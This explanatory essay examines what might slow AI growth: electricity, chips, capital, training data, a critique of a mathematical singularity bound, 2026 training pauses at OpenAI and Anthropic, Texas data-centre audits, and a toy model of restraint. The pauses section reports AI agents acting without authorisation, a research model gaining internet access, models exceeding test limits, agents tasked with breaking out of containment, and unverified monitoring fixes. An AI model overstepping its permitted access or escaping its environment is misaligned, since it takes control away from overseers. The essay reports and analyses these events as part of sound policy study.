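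A power shortage would not necessarily slow training first. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that, for a popular model, answering users' questions takes far more energy than training, so a company short of power could limit customers' use and keep training. The lost revenue would eventually reduce what it could spend on the next model.

### Chips

AI demand raises chip prices, as it did in the memory market, and chipmakers need from a few months to about three years to add output. AI companies can get more chips sooner by outbidding phone and PC makers, so computing power for AI can grow faster than the chip industry as a whole. This works only until AI companies are buying most of the chips. A shortage slows both training and the experiments that lead to better algorithms, although more efficient algorithms partly make up for the missing chips.

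### Capital, and the revenue that pays for more of it

Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that some of the largest technology companies needed about $600 billion a year in revenue to break even on their spending on AI data centres, and were $500 billion short. Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta still planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before.

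Revenue drives a reinforcing loop because more capacity serves more customers, whose payments fund more capacity. Suppose each dollar of capacity earns 60 cents a year after running costs, the company reinvests all of it, and a fifth of the capacity wears out each year. Capacity then grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. If each doubling of capacity cuts the earnings per dollar by 19 per cent, because the company serves the most profitable customers first, growth stops when capacity is 39 times its original size. Each dollar then earns 20 cents a year, just enough to replace what wears out.

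Investment can hide this balancing loop from outsiders who look at the growth figures. If investors add 27 cents a year for every dollar of capacity, capacity never stops growing, because their money alone more than covers the 20 cents lost to wear. At 100 times its original size, capacity is still growing by 22 per cent a year, and the company looks healthy. But if the investors then leave, earnings of 15 cents per dollar of capacity can't cover the wear, and capacity starts to shrink by about 5 per cent a year.

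Better AI can also raise the limit. If new models doubled the earnings from each dollar of capacity, growth without investors would stop at about 390 times the original size instead of 39. Whether capital slows AI therefore depends on whether customers' willingness to pay rises faster than new capacity pushes prices down. The spending plans show that investors expect this, but they could be wrong.

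### Training data

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. That is much less than the tens of billions they spend on computing power, but some people guess that about a fifth of that computing power is used to generate data.

The shortage of training data is fairly easy to relieve where a computer can check the answers. A model can write many maths problems with solutions, and the company trains the next model only on those whose solutions pass the check. For maths and code at least, this weakens Bhardwaj and colleagues' claim that synthetic data is a fix that fails, because checking keeps most errors out of later training.

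Other kinds of work still need people. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, told Transformer that the supply of top specialists to test AI against attacks is limited, and that companies that go too fast will "just produce slop". As models master the common skills, fewer experts have the remaining ones, so growth tightens this limit on further growth. But growth also loosens the limit when better models produce and check more of their own data.

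Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI systems that have automated their own research to find a way to learn from much less data, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager has also had years of practice at seeing and moving, however. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, the first recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. Delays like this could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

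Reed's argument is stronger for chipmaking than for software, where the experts work at the AI companies and code is easy to test. The need for data could therefore slow the spread of AI to other work while the research loop stays fast.

### Comparing the brakes

Public opposition and companies' own reactions to accidents are brakes too, and this year both of them have stopped something.

| Brake | Does AI growth strengthen it? | Delay | Who can relieve it, and how fast? | What does it slow? |
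|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, if demand outgrows supply | Months for a grid review, years for large plants and power lines | Utilities, in years; companies can limit customers' use at once | Deployment first, then capability |
| Chips | Yes, through prices and waiting times | Months to about three years | Chipmakers, over the same period; AI companies can outbid other buyers sooner | Both |
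| Capital | Yes, if extra capacity earns less | Possibly years, while investors cover the gap | Investors, within months | Both |
| Training data | Partly, since better models also make data | Months to years | AI companies, quickly for checkable tasks; experts, slowly for others | Mostly capability |
| Public response | Yes, if new projects provoke opposition | Months in Texas | Governors and regulators, in a day; legislatures, more slowly | Mostly deployment |
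| Company response | Yes, if more capable models cause more incidents | Days to months | The company itself, at any time | Capability, and the release of new models |

The delays are rough estimates, and some are based on judgment rather than measurement. But for each brake on growth in the table, someone can remove it and usually profits from doing so.

### What the mathematics can rule out

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn limits like these into proofs that AI capability can't become infinite in finite time. Their main bound is

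dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t)

Here I is capability, and φ is the speed at which a facility can process information. That speed depends on whichever is scarcest among usable power, memory speed and data connections. Φ is how much improvement the same amount of processing brings at each level of capability.

The power limit comes from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Real chips use far more energy per bit, so this limit is far above what they can achieve.

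Dividing by Φ and integrating gives

∫ dI/Φ(I) ≤ ∫ φ(t) dt

If power is capped, the right-hand side is finite over any finite time. If reaching infinite capability would require the left-hand side to be infinite, capability can't become infinite in finite time. This is Ord's test with a physical limit on one side.

The proof therefore needs an assumption about Φ as well as a cap on power. With power capped, there is no singularity if Φ grows no faster than in proportion to capability. But if Φ = I^1.5 and φ is fixed at 0.5 a year, capability follows the earlier installed-base equation and becomes infinite after four years on constant power. Even when Φ = I, the bound allows capability to grow exponentially at a rate of 0.5 a year, so proving that capability stays finite doesn't show that a power cap slows it much.

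For chip fabrication, Jafari and colleagues assume that prices rise with the number of orders and that expanding quickly costs extra. Computing power can then grow at most in proportion to capital. If capital grows at 0.5 a year and chip production at 0.1, a 1 per cent rise in capital brings at most 0.2 per cent more computing power in the long run. AI companies can exceed this limit for a while by buying chips that would otherwise go to other customers.

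For financing, they assume that a company can raise at most a fixed share of its capital from outside each year, and that profits grow at most in proportion to capital. Capital then grows at most exponentially. In the earlier example, the growth rate is at most 0.67 a year, which is 0.6 from earnings plus 0.27 from investors, minus 0.2 for wear. But these assumptions treat profit as depending only on capital. If better AI keeps raising the profit from the same capital, as investors hope, the growth rate can keep rising too.

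When it adds up the loops, the framework also leaves out how much capital an increase in capability attracts. It multiplies only two effects, that of computing power on progress and that of capital on computing power. If 1 per cent more capability brought in 2 per cent more capital, this loop would actually contribute twice what the formula gives.

Jafari and colleagues want companies to estimate the total elasticity from benchmark scores and treat a value above 1 as a warning. Testing for this is a good idea, but the result depends on where the scale starts. An index that grows exponentially has an elasticity of exactly 1. Adding 10 points to every score changes nothing about the AI, but the measured elasticity is then 2 when the new score is 20. The paper claims that its elasticities don't depend on such choices, which is wrong for a shift like this one. Its recommended score also measures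 how close errors on fixed tests have come to the lowest possible level, so it has a maximum and can't become infinite even if the AI's abilities keep growing.

The paper leaves systems with delays mostly to future work. This is a serious omission for a method of control, because a power cap that takes effect late may come after most of the growth has happened.

### The pauses of 2026

Several organisations paused work this year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, covers the company's first pause, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), and the Straits Times reports its end in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In Texas, pauses began when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking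 to join the grid, Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*.

| Pause | Trigger | Delay | Duration | Did activity resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some training of its latest models, August | Unauthorised activity by its AI agents in July | Up to five weeks | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI, training of its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Days at most | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
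| Anthropic, higher-risk training environments, summer | Models exceeded the limits of their tests from April on | About three months before the company disclosed it | Several weeks | Yes |
| Texas, grid approvals, 3 August | The queue of requests and local opposition | Months | At least 117 days | No sign of it by 28 November |
| Texas, environmental permits, 21 September | The unfinished audit | Seven weeks after the first order | Eight weeks | Yes, by 16 November |

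The company pauses look like balancing loops, because more capable models caused the incidents that stopped their training, but the loops were weak. An eleven-day pause is only 3 per cent of a year, and METR still found that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. OpenAI did keep one restriction and now trains its models without internet access.

AI also helped to end the September pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws the agents found. More capable AI therefore strengthened both the reason to pause and the means to resume. It is less clear whether the repairs are good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses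 affecting its production safeguards, but in late October the groups said they hadn't verified the fixes.

#### What Texas stopped

The audit was partly a reaction to public anger, but Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals, and that Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements. ERCOT suspended its first group study and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more.

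Opposition to data centres had been growing in both parties all year, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Residents worried about the grid, pollution from gas generators, and water. The local harms of AI are now slowing its growth, at least in one state. Bhardwaj and colleagues thought this link was missing in early 2025.

In October, during the second pause, campaigners noticed that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits for data centres. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper. It resumed normal reviews in November, before ERCOT had published any findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX has since received an air pollution permit for a planned $24 billion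 data centre.

The National Law Review points out that a permit to build doesn't provide a connection to the grid, and that the grid pause appears to remain in force. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. The restrictions could therefore tighten soon, but they apply to buildings in Texas, and companies can train and run their models elsewhere.

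### The cost of pausing alone

Competition is one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' reinforcing loops, and it also limits how long anyone will pause. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. It would lose about an eighth of that lead in an 11-day pause and more than 60 per cent in an eight-week pause. It could accept the shorter pause but might refuse the longer one, even if the problem took eight weeks to fix.

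If all companies paused together, none would fall behind the others, but each would have to trust the others to stop. As AI becomes more valuable, each day of pausing costs more in lost revenue. Growth therefore strengthens both the reasons to pause and the pressure to resume, and nobody has measured which grows faster.

### How fast would restraint have to grow?

Contributors to an online forum have built a system dynamics model of AI governance in which AI capability contributes to its own growth. In the model, harm and loss of control anger the public, which leads to regulation that limits capability. Activists speed up the regulation, and industry lobbying obstructs it.

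The group revised the model whenever its results seemed implausible, so plausible results can't count as evidence for it. They also haven't yet tested how much the results depend on the chosen numbers. But a small companion model of theirs illustrates the problem of restraint well. These equations behave as they describe:

gap = capability − restraint

d(capability)/dt = a × gap

d(restraint)/dt = b × gap

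The gap itself grows at the rate a − b. Restraint wins only if b is larger than a, meaning that the gap produces new restraint faster than it produces new capability. With a at 0.5 a year, capability starting at 1 and no restraint at the start, the results are:

| b (a year) | Capability after 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 22,026 | Exponential growth at 0.5 a year |
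| 0.4 | 9.6 | 32.9 | Exponential growth at 0.1 a year |
| 0.5 | 6 | 11 | Growth by 0.5 every year |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 | Levels off at 6 |

These results assume that restraint responds to the gap immediately. If it responds to an earlier gap, b = 0.6 makes capability level off only if the delay is less than about 1.8 years. A stronger response tolerates less delay because it overcorrects, and with b = 1 the limit is 1.2 years. Once the delay reaches 1/a, which is two years here, no value of b can make capability level off. If capability grew twice as fast, this two-year limit would fall to one year.

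By this standard, OpenAI's response in September was easily fast enough, and a law that took three years would be too late however strict it was. But restraint also has to last. In these equations it accumulates and stays in place, whereas most of what OpenAI stopped had started again after 11 days.
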